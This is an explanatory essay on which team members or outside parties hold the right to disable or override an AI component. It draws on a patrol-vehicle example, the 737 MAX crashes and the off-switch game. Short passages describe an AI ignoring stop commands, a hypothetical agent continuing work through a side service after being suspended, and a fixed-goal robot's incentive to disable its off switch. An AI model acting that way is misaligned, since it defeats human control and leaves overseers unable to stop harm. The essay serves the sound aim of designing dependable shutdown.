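# Who may switch off the AI in a human-machine team

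## The team, the AI component and the right to switch it off

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more AI components that share a task and depend on each other's work. Vehicle crews, aircrews, clinical teams and military units now work this way. The AI component is the part of the team's equipment that uses AI to perceive, advise, decide or act, and that someone can in principle switch off while the rest keeps running. Examples include a lane-keeping system in a truck and a program that reads hospital scans and flags those a doctor should look at first.

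People need a way to stop an AI component when it goes wrong. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) lists override and shut-down among the things a robotic teammate must allow, and adds that using them must not harm the crew or the vehicle. Its sample requirement refers to "the operator" in the singular, but most teams have several people. A manufacturer and often an employer or a government are also involved, and any of these people or organisations may want to be able to switch the component off.

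Legal scholars have begun to address this problem. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examines who should have the authority to interrupt an AI agent, what should trigger an interruption, and who is liable for a mistaken stop. It also cites law professor Jonathan Zittrain's warning that AI agents may end up like space junk if nobody settles who has the authority to turn them off.

A control right here means the recognised authority to disable, override or restart the AI component, and its holder is whoever has that authority. The recognition may come from a law, a contract, a standing order or the team's own rules, but being able to reach the switch does not by itself give someone a control right.

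### The patrol vehicle

In one example, a patrol vehicle has an AI component that detects hazards on the route and steers around them. A driver sits at the wheel, and a crew commander rides alongside and is in charge of the vehicle and its mission. The maker runs a remote support centre that monitors this vehicle and many others of the same type over a data link.

The driver can see the road and, when the steering tugs left, can look up and find that the "obstacle" is a shadow. The commander knows the mission's deadline, the radio report of an ambush two kilometres back, and why halting on this stretch would be worse than driving it with erratic steering. The support centre sees neither the shadow nor the ambush, but it may have data showing that a swerve the driver takes for a one-off has happened to thirty vehicles since the last software update, always with the sun low and no obstacle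 there.

Real teams divide their attention in much the same way. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a battle tank in which the commander searches for the next target through an independent sight while the gunner concentrates on hitting the current one. In the air traffic control case in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), front-line controllers know the traffic and weather in their own sector, while supervisors monitor the performance of the automated tools and the controllers' workload across many sectors.

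It is not a defect that team members see the situation differently. Research on team situation awareness, meaning how well a team perceives what is going on, understands it and anticipates what comes next, calls for compatible pictures. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that how much the members must share depends on how closely their tasks interlock. But because each person decides on different evidence, the decision to switch off the AI will depend on who makes it.

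### Disabling, overriding and the acts in between

"Switching it off" covers several acts, and a person may have a right to some of them and not to others.

Disabling the component means stopping it from acting or advising until someone turns it back on. For example, the driver presses the switch and steers by hand for the rest of the patrol. Overriding the component means replacing or blocking one of its outputs while the component stays on. For example, the driver holds the wheel straight when the component starts to swerve around a cardboard box, and the component resumes steering a moment later.

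A veto in advance rules out a kind of action before the component attempts it. The commander, who has been told of mines along the verge, sets the component before departure to stay on the paved road whatever it detects. Reducing the component's functions takes away part of its job. For example, the commander might turn off its control of the steering but leave its hazard warnings on.

The restart right is the authority to return a disabled component to work. Suppose the driver disables the component in a dust storm and the commander wants it back on once the air clears. If the commander can restart it without anyone else's agreement, the driver's decision lasts only as long as the commander agrees with it.

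People can also intervene in subtler ways than switching the AI off. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) ranks interventions by the mental effort they take, from switching a system off for a set time, to taking over in fine steps, to temporarily changing its data or thresholds. In its example of a self-parking car, the owner can take the wheel or stand between the car and a tree so that the sensors register an obstacle and the car turns sooner. In the patrol vehicle, anyone who may adjust the threshold for what counts as a hazard has much of the power to disable the AI component. If the threshold is high enough, the component will never steer around anything, even though its status light stays green.

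The US National Academies' research review *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) separates adaptable automation, where the human operator sets how much the machine does, from adaptive automation, where the system sets it. Adaptable automation has mostly done better in studies comparing the two on workload, task performance and user preference, though the evidence is limited. However, a busy operator may have no time to adjust the automation.

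### Ability, authority and responsibility

The ability to stop the component, permission to stop it and responsibility for what follows are separate, and in the patrol vehicle they could easily belong to three different people. A technician at the support centre can use a maintenance login to shut the component down in a second, but the maker's contract forbids using it on a moving vehicle. The commander may order a shut-down but has no switch within reach. The driver is responsible for what follows and is named on the accident report.

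The ability to switch off the AI requires more than a working button. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) defines ability to include the skill to perceive what the system is doing, to decide and to act, as well as resources such as tools and time. A driver whose car alerts them at the last second has little ability to control it, however good the brakes. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a defence white paper, adds two conditions that matter for anyone at a distance: operators must be able to inspect a decision to override it meaningfully, and the override command must reach the platform over the connection that exists in the field. If the enemy jams its link, a support centre can no longer switch off the AI, even though it still has the right to.

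Authority is permission to act, which is different from the ability to act. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a preprint from a security company, that another part of a system can still refuse an approved request, while an administrator without formal approval may get the same result through an update or a recovery procedure. They call this effective power "execution authority", using "authority" in nearly the opposite sense. Chirgwin (2026) observes in *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* that an operator may fully understand a situation and still be unsure whether they have permission to act.

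Responsibility is the duty to see that things go right and to answer for it when they do not. A machine can have ability and, in a sense, authority, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reserve responsibility for people.

They also restate, for AI, a rule from earlier research on human-machine systems. A person's ability to control should be no smaller than their authority to control, and their authority no smaller than their responsibility:

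ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody measures these on a common scale, so the signs are best read as nesting. Everything a person answers for should fall within what they may do, and everything they may do should fall within what they can do. The reverse is not required. A driver who can disable the component but is not permitted to does not break the rule, provided nobody blames the driver for leaving the component on. The rule can therefore show that a proposed arrangement is unsound, but it cannot by itself determine who should hold the right to switch the component off.

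A team can break this rule by giving someone more authority than ability. In the patrol vehicle, for example, the driver might have the final word on steering. But after the component has steered faultlessly for three hours, the driver is watching the scenery and would need several seconds to work out what is happening. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the same warning about drivers of fully autonomous cars, who lose track of the situation and eventually lose skill, and about managers who approve an AI system's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates themselves. The National Academies cite a finding, known as the automation conundrum, that as automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to be aware of critical information and less able to take over. A team can therefore satisfy the rule on the day of delivery and violate it a year later,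 even if its procedures haven't changed.

A person can also have more responsibility than authority. For example, the regulations might hold the driver responsible for any collision, while only the commander may switch off the AI component. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) calls this a responsibility-authority double bind, in which a person has a role to fill but lacks the authority to control what leads to the outcome.

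People can be in the same bind even when they have a formal right to override the machine. In *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods wrote in 1985 about computer programs that gave expert advice, and doubted that users who could override them in principle could do so in practice. Users who could only accept or reject the advice, and who faced a heavy penalty for a mistaken override, might stop overriding at all, while others might reject everything the machine offered. A driver who faces a disciplinary hearing after every unnecessary stop is in this position, even if the manual allows drivers to stop.

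Blame tends to fall on whoever is closest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which deals with software agents, describes cases where a person lacked the authority, tools or time to halt an action, and responsibility "followed proximity rather than control". It recommends testing a person's powers with the access that person really has. This advice also works well for the patrol vehicle, where it means testing the driver's own switch and login while the vehicle is moving. An engineer's demonstration in the workshop proves very little about whether the driver can switch off the AI.

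The rule also limits the authority that any human can claim. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that the familiar principle that humans must have final authority over automation holds only in some contexts, because human capabilities are limited. The US Air Force has fitted fighter aircraft with a system that takes over flight control when a crash into terrain is imminent. In those few seconds, the pilot may no longer have the ability on which the rule bases authority. The National Academies credit the system with saving several lives but add that it may make pilots complacent.

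### Three arrangements

Three ways of placing the right to disable recur across human-machine teams.

Under commander-only control, only the person in charge of the team may disable the AI component or order it disabled. A driver who thinks the steering is failing has to tell the commander and wait for the order. This fits the view of command that *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) sets out for military robots, in which the commander sets the intent and limits and keeps ultimate authority over the mission, while AI-enabled systems carry out parts of it.

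Self-service control lets the team member who works with, wears or carries the component disable it without asking. For example, a driver can switch it off, and the commander finds out when the driver starts steering.

With third-party override, someone outside the team, such as a supplier, a remote centre, a regulator or an ally, may disable the component. The support centre could shut down the steering in the patrol vehicle and every vehicle like it without anyone on board agreeing.

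A team can give the right to switch off the AI to more than one role. In the air traffic control case of *Keeping an Eye on AI*, both controllers and supervisors can override AI recommendations in their sector and disable a malfunctioning system. A team can also use a lockout, which is a design or rule that prevents a particular person from disabling the component, such as a cover over the driver's switch that only the commander's key opens. Whoever holds the right relies on the fallback, which is whatever does the component's job after it is switched off. The fallback may be a person, a simpler controller or a safe halt.

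### Wrongful stops and missed stops

A holder can make two kinds of mistake. A wrongful stop is disabling or overriding a component that was working correctly. A missed stop is leaving a component on when someone should have disabled or overridden it.

| | The component was working correctly | The component was failing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stopped or overrode it | Wrongful stop | Justified stop |
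| Everyone left it alone | Justified reliance | Missed stop |

The grid comes from signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell a real signal from noise, where the two errors are the false alarm and the miss. Flemisch and colleagues apply it to actions and failures to act. They stress that people often have to choose under time pressure and can tell only in hindsight which box their choice belongs in.

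Woods used the theory to describe people who filter a machine's output. It splits their performance into sensitivity, which is how well they can tell correct output from incorrect output, and the response criterion, which is how much evidence they want before rejecting output. Telling the driver to switch the AI off more readily shifts only the criterion, so the driver will miss fewer necessary stops but make more wrongful ones. To reduce both errors, the driver has to get better at telling a real fault from an odd but correct manoeuvre, or someone with better information has to make the decision.

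The crew may not agree on what counts as the component "working correctly". Flemisch and colleagues make the general point that good and bad outcomes depend on the values of whoever is in control. If the component brakes for a figure at the roadside, the driver may call that correct, while a commander trying to escape an ambush may call it a dangerous failure. Unless the team has agreed beforehand what the component is for, it may be unable to settle afterwards which error somebody made.

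### In the loop, on the loop

Discussions of human control over AI mostly use two phrases. A human is "in the loop" when the system needs a person's approval before taking consequential actions, and "on the loop" when the system acts by default while a person monitors it and can prevent, change or override its actions.

The wording of the first phrase follows *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), and that of the second largely follows *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026). Usage varies, though. A definition quoted in *The Law of Stop* puts a person "in" the loop if she can intervene in an individual decision, which would include a driver who only watches but could grab the wheel.

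Even with settled definitions, both phrases describe how a human relates to the machine's decisions without specifying which human. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats "who" as a separate design decision from when a person steps in, what they can do and through which channel.

Being in the loop does not guarantee any power. *Humanwashing* (2026) separates loops that carry control from loops that carry only information. A commander who receives a message each time the component changes course is in the loop in the everyday sense, but may have no means of stopping it. Similarly, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that "human in the loop" is too weak a safeguard because a person can be in the chain without being able to reject the model's output.

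A purchase contract for the patrol vehicle could promise a human on the loop at all times. The maker would keep that promise whether the driver had the switch, the commander held the only key, or a technician watched from another continent.

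## What happens when the component is switched off

Switching off an AI component takes several steps. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the component and send the command. The system then has to check who sent the command and halt the component, and the fallback has to take over. Finally, someone has to confirm that the component has stopped. If any step fails or takes too long, the stop may come too late to help the people in the vehicle.

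### The stop sequence

In the patrol vehicle, the first sign of a fault might be the steering pulling left on an empty road. The driver could miss it or blame a soft tyre. A fault can also set off so many warnings that nobody can tell where it started. After an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, French investigators concluded that a succession of failure messages had kept the crew from quickly diagnosing blocked airspeed probes. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites this crash along with research showing that competing alerts can narrow people's attention and delay their response.

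Next, the driver has to decide whether to do nothing, override a single swerve, or disable the steering altogether. A driver who suspects that the component has detected something real may wait for a second swerve to be sure, but on a narrow road that swerve may put the vehicle in the ditch.

The command then has to get from the person to the machine. The driver needs a switch within reach, the commander has to make an order heard over the engine, and the support centre needs a working data link.

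A dashboard switch works for anyone who can reach it, but a radio command could come from an impostor, so the vehicle has to authenticate the sender. Its designers may also want a second person to confirm the command. These checks take time and can reject a genuine command, for example because the support centre's security certificate has expired.

Even a command that passes the checks may not halt the component. If the switch only sends a message to the component's software and the software has frozen, the message has no effect. A switch that physically disconnects the component from the steering motor would still work. An AI system may also fail to comply with a command to stop.

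When the component that steers a vehicle is switched off, a driver or backup controller has to take over. A driver holding a map in both hands is not ready to steer, and a backup controller may need a moment to detect the road's position.

The last step is to confirm that the component has stopped steering. The crew needs a reading from the steering motor itself, or the driver can turn the wheel and feel whether anything pushes back. A dashboard light may not be enough, because it may go out when the driver presses the switch even if the component is still steering.

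### The time budget

*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military AI in Eurasia Review, treats detecting the problem, deciding, delivering the command and confirming its effect as a sequence with a single deadline. If these steps together take longer than the time left before the harm, the stop cannot prevent that harm. The piece sets no general limit in seconds because the deadline depends on the hazard.

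For the patrol vehicle, the arithmetic is simple. The distance it covers before a stop takes effect is its speed multiplied by the delay:

distance = speed × delay

The distances below are for a speed of 15 metres a second, or 54 kilometres an hour. Each delay runs from the component's first wrong movement to when it stops steering. The delays are assumptions for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

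| Who stops the component | Assumed delay | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1.5 s | 22.5 m |
| Commander, through the driver | 5 s | 75 m |
| Remote centre | 20 s | 300 m |

The commander's delay is longer because the commander has to speak and the driver has to hear, understand and act. The remote centre's delay includes the time for data to reach a technician, for the technician to make sense of it, and for the command to travel back and pass the vehicle's checks.

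If the component is steering towards a washed-out culvert 60 metres ahead at 15 metres per second, the crew has four seconds before the vehicle reaches it. Of the driver, the commander and the support centre, only the driver can switch the component off in time. If the fallback is to halt the vehicle, braking takes another 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres at an assumed deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, so even the driver needs 45 metres in all.

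A vehicle runs out of room faster when it drifts sideways. At one metre a second, with 1.5 metres of road to spare, it reaches the edge after 1.5 seconds, just as the driver's stop takes effect.

A slower vehicle travels less far before anyone can intervene. At three metres a second, about a jogging pace, it covers 60 metres in the 20 seconds the remote centre takes to respond. The centre can also act before a fault occurs. If its data show that the false swerves happen when the sun is low, it can disable the steering while the vehicle is still parked.

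Real remote stops can take much longer than 20 seconds. Eurasia Review cites a cybersecurity test in which the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute found no resulting real-world harm. At 15 metres a second, the patrol vehicle would travel 54 kilometres in an hour.

### Why off is not always safe

Switching off an AI component is safe only if the person or system that takes over can handle the situation at that moment. Some components are fairly safe to switch off at any time. If a hospital turns off the program that flags urgent scans, doctors can read the scans in the order they arrive, although an urgent one may wait longer. But if the component is steering a vehicle round a bend or flying an aircraft, someone has to take over immediately.

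### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, show how stopping an automated function can go wrong. The function at fault, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed a fixed rule and was not AI. But the pilots had to notice it, stop it and take over its work, as the crew of the patrol vehicle would.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's new engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS acted when a sensor measured this angle above a threshold, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots also adjust, or trim, this stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column.

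The NTSB describes two ways the pilots could stop MCAS. They could trim electrically with switches on each control wheel, which stopped or reversed MCAS's movement of the stabiliser. This only overrode MCAS, which moved the stabiliser again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. They could also disable MCAS with two cutout switches, but these disconnected their own electric trim from the stabiliser motor too, so they then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

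In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once and turned it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft manually for the rest of the flight. On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew used electric trim against MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes but did not fully counter its last few movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

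Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the flight almost second by second. Shortly after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right stayed near 15. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and kept shaking almost until the end of the flight.

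When the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain trimmed it up for about two seconds, and five seconds later MCAS started again. This time he trimmed against it for nine seconds. The first officer suggested using the cutout switches and the captain agreed. They probably moved the switches about 38 seconds after MCAS first acted.

The cutout worked, and when MCAS issued another nose-down command five seconds later, the stabiliser did not move. But it was still at 2.3 units, compared with 5.6 at take-off, on a scale where zero is fully nose-down. The aircraft was flying at 332 knots and getting faster. For the next two and a half minutes, the crew pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms), and whenever only one pilot pulled, the nose dropped. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it wasn't working. Aviation Safety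 Network, an accident database, attributes this to the force needed to turn the trim wheel.

The captain then said "Put them up", and the cockpit recorder picked up a click like that of the cutout switches. The pilots had their electric trim back, but they had also turned MCAS back on. They made two short nose-up inputs. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1, and the aircraft went into a dive. The recordings ended 23 seconds after that movement began. All 157 people on board died.

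The cutout had left the stabiliser in the position set by MCAS and the captain's partial corrections. If the switches had disconnected only MCAS, the crew could have kept trimming electrically without triggering it again. After the Lion Air crash, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had told 737 MAX pilots to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. That instruction worked only if the pilots could turn the hand wheel.

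Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement, trim against it immediately and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, all without exceptional skill or strength. On that basis it classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Its simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but left out the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude readings that the same faulty sensor would cause. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

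Investigators disagree about how much the pilots contributed. Ethiopian investigators blamed only Boeing and called the dive "unrecoverable", and French and American investigators harshly criticised their report, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). In the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators faulted the design and certification of MCAS, but also the airline's maintenance, its pilots and a parts supplier, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). Whatever the pilots' share of the blame, the cutout switches took away a tool that the Ethiopian crew badly needed.

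The patrol vehicle would have the same flaw if switching off the AI steering also switched off the power steering. The driver would stop the swerve but then have to steer a heavy vehicle by muscle alone.

### Fallback designs

One fallback is a simpler backup controller. In the patrol vehicle, it might follow the edge of the road at low speed and leave the driver to brake for obstacles. Engineers can test a few fixed rules more thoroughly than a complex AI model, but the backup needs its own sensors and connection to the steering. If it relies on the same mud-covered camera as the AI component, it may misjudge the road edge in the same way and drive into a ditch.

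Another fallback is to leave the component's hazard warnings on while the driver steers, which works well if the fault is in the steering. If the fault is in the detection, the crew will keep hearing false obstacle warnings while the driver is trying to concentrate on the road.

A controlled halt slows the vehicle to a stop while keeping it on the road. It suits faults that nobody on board understands, because a vehicle that has stopped doesn't need working steering. However, a commander who has just heard about an ambush may prefer to keep moving with bad steering, so the crew needs a way to cancel an automatic halt. For an aircraft, the nearest equivalent is an automatic landing. In 2019, Garmin's G3000 became the first cockpit system for small private aircraft that could fly to the nearest airport and land if the pilot stopped responding.

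Trains have long had a simpler device for drivers who stop responding, the dead man's switch. The driver holds down a handle or pedal, and letting go applies the brakes. The device failed at Waterfall, south of Sydney, in 2003, when a driver had a fatal heart attack and his slumped body kept the pedal down. Many trains now also require the driver to respond to a signal every minute or so, and brake if the driver doesn't. People sometimes defeat such devices on purpose. Powerboats have a cord that cuts the engine if the person steering falls overboard, but some people tie it to the boat for convenience.

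If the driver of a self-steering vehicle is wounded and a dead man's switch disables the AI component, the vehicle has nothing to steer it. It would be better for the switch to start a controlled halt and leave the component steering until the vehicle has stopped.

Spacecraft use a similar device in case they lose contact with the ground. Each valid command resets a timer, and if the timer runs out, the spacecraft runs a preset series of recovery steps. The patrol vehicle could slow down when it loses its link to the support centre, but then an enemy with a jammer could slow down every patrol in the area.

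### When the fallback is a person

In many teams, the person who used to do the job takes over when the AI is switched off. The 1.5 seconds for the driver in the time budget is based on someone who is watching the road with hands near the wheel. If the driver is distracted and needs six seconds to take over, the vehicle covers 90 metres in that time, further than it would go while an alert driver waited for the commander's order.

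Researchers call this loss of awareness, and the loss of manual skill that can come with it, the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Monitoring also gives people fewer chances to learn how the machine works. Train drivers can develop the problem when automatic operation reduces how much they drive manually.

Some researchers blame this problem for accidents as different as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the Knight Capital trading failure in 2012. This is hard to prove because accidents usually have several causes. The 2009 Air France crash is another common example, but the failure messages in that cockpit might have confused even a crew that had been flying by hand all night.

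People also get little practice at emergencies. The NTSB cites 2005 NASA research by Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, which found that emergencies take extra effort partly because pilots have few chances to practise the skills needed. A person's total experience may not show how much of this practice they have had. The captain of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had 8,122 flying hours, but only 103 of them were on the 737 MAX.

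The patrol vehicle's driver could steer by hand for part of every patrol, and practise switching the component off at speed on a closed track. Eurasia Review makes a similar recommendation for military operators, so that they don't come to depend on an AI system so much that they can't withdraw its authority. The crew loses automatic hazard avoidance while the driver steers by hand. A commander could reduce that risk by choosing quiet stretches of road, as long as the driver also gets some practice on difficult ones.

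### Processes that outlast the stop

Work that the component started may continue after the driver has taken over. Eurasia Review gives the hypothetical example of a military logistics system that can redirect shipments. An operator discovers unreliable data and suspends the system's authority to redirect them. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a software agent that handles part of the work keeps changing shipments through a separate service.

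An AI component's work can continue after the component is switched off, because a stop command reaches only the processes that engineers have connected it to. The component may have started other programs, put jobs in a queue or sent requests to other machines. Some of these may have their own logins and need nothing more from the component once they are running. The main screen can therefore correctly show that the component is off while its work continues elsewhere.

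Suppose the patrol vehicle's component has added a false obstacle to a map that the whole convoy shares. The driver switches the component off, but two minutes later the truck behind swerves to avoid the obstacle. To prevent this, the driver's command would have to cancel the component's pending messages and withdraw the false map entry. Every delegated process could also have a permission that expires after a few seconds unless the system renews it, so that any process the stop command misses would soon lose its authority.

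To show that a stop is complete, engineers have to test it while the component is busy. On a closed track, they could have the driver press the switch in the middle of a swerve, while map updates and route requests are still queued. They would then check the records of the steering motor, the map server and the other vehicles for anything the component or its delegated processes did after the stop. The component's own log isn't enough, because a faulty component may record its actions incorrectly. Eurasia Review recommends that the records come from the systems that grant permissions, carry out actions and register their effects, and that the AI be unable to alter them.

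The test should include bad conditions, such as a broken data link, an overloaded computer or a sensor that fails halfway through the stop. Engineers should repeat it whenever the component gets new software, new tools or new permissions. If records are missing, engineers can't count the test as a pass. Eurasia Review argues that the organisation should in that case reduce the AI's permissions and move to a safer mode that it has already tested. Anyone allowed to restart the component should first wait for evidence that everything has stopped.

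Engineers should measure how long it takes for the last delegated process to stop and the vehicle to reach a safe state, and report the slowest result as well as the average. If the stop takes one second in 99 runs and 30 seconds in the hundredth, the average is about 1.3 seconds, but a vehicle moving at 15 metres a second would travel 450 metres during the slowest run.

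## When a person's power to override improves the result

Stopping the AI can leave the team worse off, even when the stop works as the engineers intended, if the person who ordered it was mistaken. Before giving someone the power to override the AI, a team should consider what it would gain, which depends on how often the AI and the person are each right and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

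### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which in the model covers every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

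The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but the human can't spell out exactly what that is. The robot can therefore only estimate U, the value of the action, while the human knows it. Being off has a value of zero, so U is positive if acting is better and negative if it is worse.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether such a robot would leave its off switch alone. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't reach the goal once it has been turned off. A team deciding whether to give someone the right to override can likewise ask whether the result is better with the person's decision or without it.

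Suppose the human judges perfectly. If the robot acts at once, the result is the average of U, with good and bad actions mixed together. If it switches itself off, the result is zero. If it waits, the human lets every good action through and stops every bad one, so the result is U when U is positive and zero otherwise:

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over all the values the robot considers possible. Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

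### A worked example

Suppose the patrol vehicle's component starts to swerve. A correct swerve is worth 10 to the team, a wrong one costs 20, and blocking the swerve is worth 0. These numbers are invented. If 70% of swerves are correct, a component that acts alone yields, on average:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

A driver who judged perfectly would raise this to 7, by keeping all the correct swerves and blocking all the wrong ones. A real driver makes mistakes. If the driver misjudges a share e of the swerves, whether they are correct or not, the result is:

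0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 when e is below about 46%, so a driver who does only slightly better than a coin toss improves the result.

If a software update makes 95% of the swerves correct, the component alone yields 8.5, and with the driver the result is 9.5 − 10.5e. The driver therefore helps only if e is below about 9.5%. A driver who is wrong one time in five used to raise the result from 1 to 4.4, but after the update the same driver lowers it from 8.5 to 7.4.

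| Share of swerves that are correct | Component alone | With a perfect driver | Driver helps if error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

As a team's components improve, the person who can override them needs better judgment for overrides to improve the result. But that person's judgment may get worse, because people who supervise reliable automation tend to lose track of what it is doing. A team should measure a driver's error rate before relying on that driver.

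A single error rate also hides a useful distinction. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the human be more reliable about good actions than about bad ones, or the reverse. In the patrol vehicle, these are the driver's rates of wrongful stops and missed stops. Overriding improves the result when the losses it prevents exceed the gains it throws away:

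(share wrong) × 20 × (share of those caught) > (share correct) × 10 × (share of those wrongly stopped)

With the 95% component, a driver who catches every fault can wrongly stop up to 10.5% of the correct swerves and still help. A driver who catches only one fault in five also helps if they wrongly stop fewer than 2.1% of the correct swerves. A team with a good component and a mediocre driver can therefore let the driver keep the right to override, but tell them to use it only when the fault is obvious.

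The team can also let the person override the AI only under certain conditions. If the component is 95% correct in ordinary light but only 70% correct when the sun is low, a driver who is correct 80% of the time should override it only when the sun is low. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, and at each step the AI either acts or asks the human. With training, it should learn to ask only when the risk is high.

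### Costs the example leaves out

In the example, blocking a swerve is worth zero, as if the fallback always worked perfectly. If a clumsy handover makes each block worth −5 instead, the driver improves the result only if their error rate is below 30% when the component is 70% correct, and below 5% when it is 95% correct. A poor fallback makes it harder for anyone's override to improve the result.

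The game also assumes that asking the human causes no delay or distraction. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the game's main results need this assumption. In the worked example, even a perfect driver adds only 1 point with the 95% component, from 8.5 to 9.5. If delay and distraction take away more than 1 point, the team does better by not asking. With the 70% component, perfect judgement adds 6 points, so asking can still help when the driver takes much longer to answer.

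Then there is the assumption that people err equally often whatever is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a "noisily rational" human, who makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. The chance that this human lets an action through is:

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how poor the human's judgement is. Judgement is perfect when β is near zero and close to random when β is very large. With β = 5, the driver allows 88% of the swerves worth 10 and only 2% of those worth −20. With the 95% component, the result is 8.35, slightly less than the component achieves alone. Correct swerves are so common that the driver loses more by wrongly stopping 12% of them than he or she gains by stopping nearly all the bad ones.

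Real emergencies may not fit this model. The Ethiopian Airlines crew's lives were at stake, and the alarms and the force on the control column made good judgement harder.

For a noisily rational human, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for what the robot gains by waiting. They assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × (responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance of correction)

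Responsiveness is how sharply, on average, the human's chance of approving an action rises with the action's value. A correction is any decision by the human that goes against the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if it were switched off at random. The human's decisions have to follow the action's real value closely enough to make up for that loss.

Their example of someone who fails this test is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car's task is clear, so σ² is small, and the toddler can't tell a fault from normal driving, so responsiveness is small too. The toddler therefore shouldn't have an off switch. They add that this conclusion depends on the toddler's capacity to reason and wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

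Although the gain grows with σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot very unsure of itself made it less useful, because it held back actions it should have taken. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from excess doubt grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### When neither side sees everything

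The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. In the patrol vehicle, the driver may see that an obstacle is a shadow, while the component's heat sensor may pick up an animal in that shadow. Garber and colleagues drop the assumption and find that even a perfectly rational human should not always make the final decision.

They give the example of an AI assistant that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

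| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average result is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code gives −1 at worst, while modern code might crash the computer. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

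Garber and colleagues prove that if one side observes everything relevant that the other observes, the pair loses nothing by letting that side decide alone. The same holds if one side can pass on everything it has observed to the other. This suggests that the patrol vehicle's display should show the driver what the component detected and which sensor detected it, so the driver can judge a swerve using both the component's evidence and their own.

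Partial improvements have less predictable effects. In some of the games, giving the human more information or allowing limited communication makes it optimal for the AI to defer less often. The pair's average result never gets worse, but a designer who wants the human to keep the last word might still reject the change.

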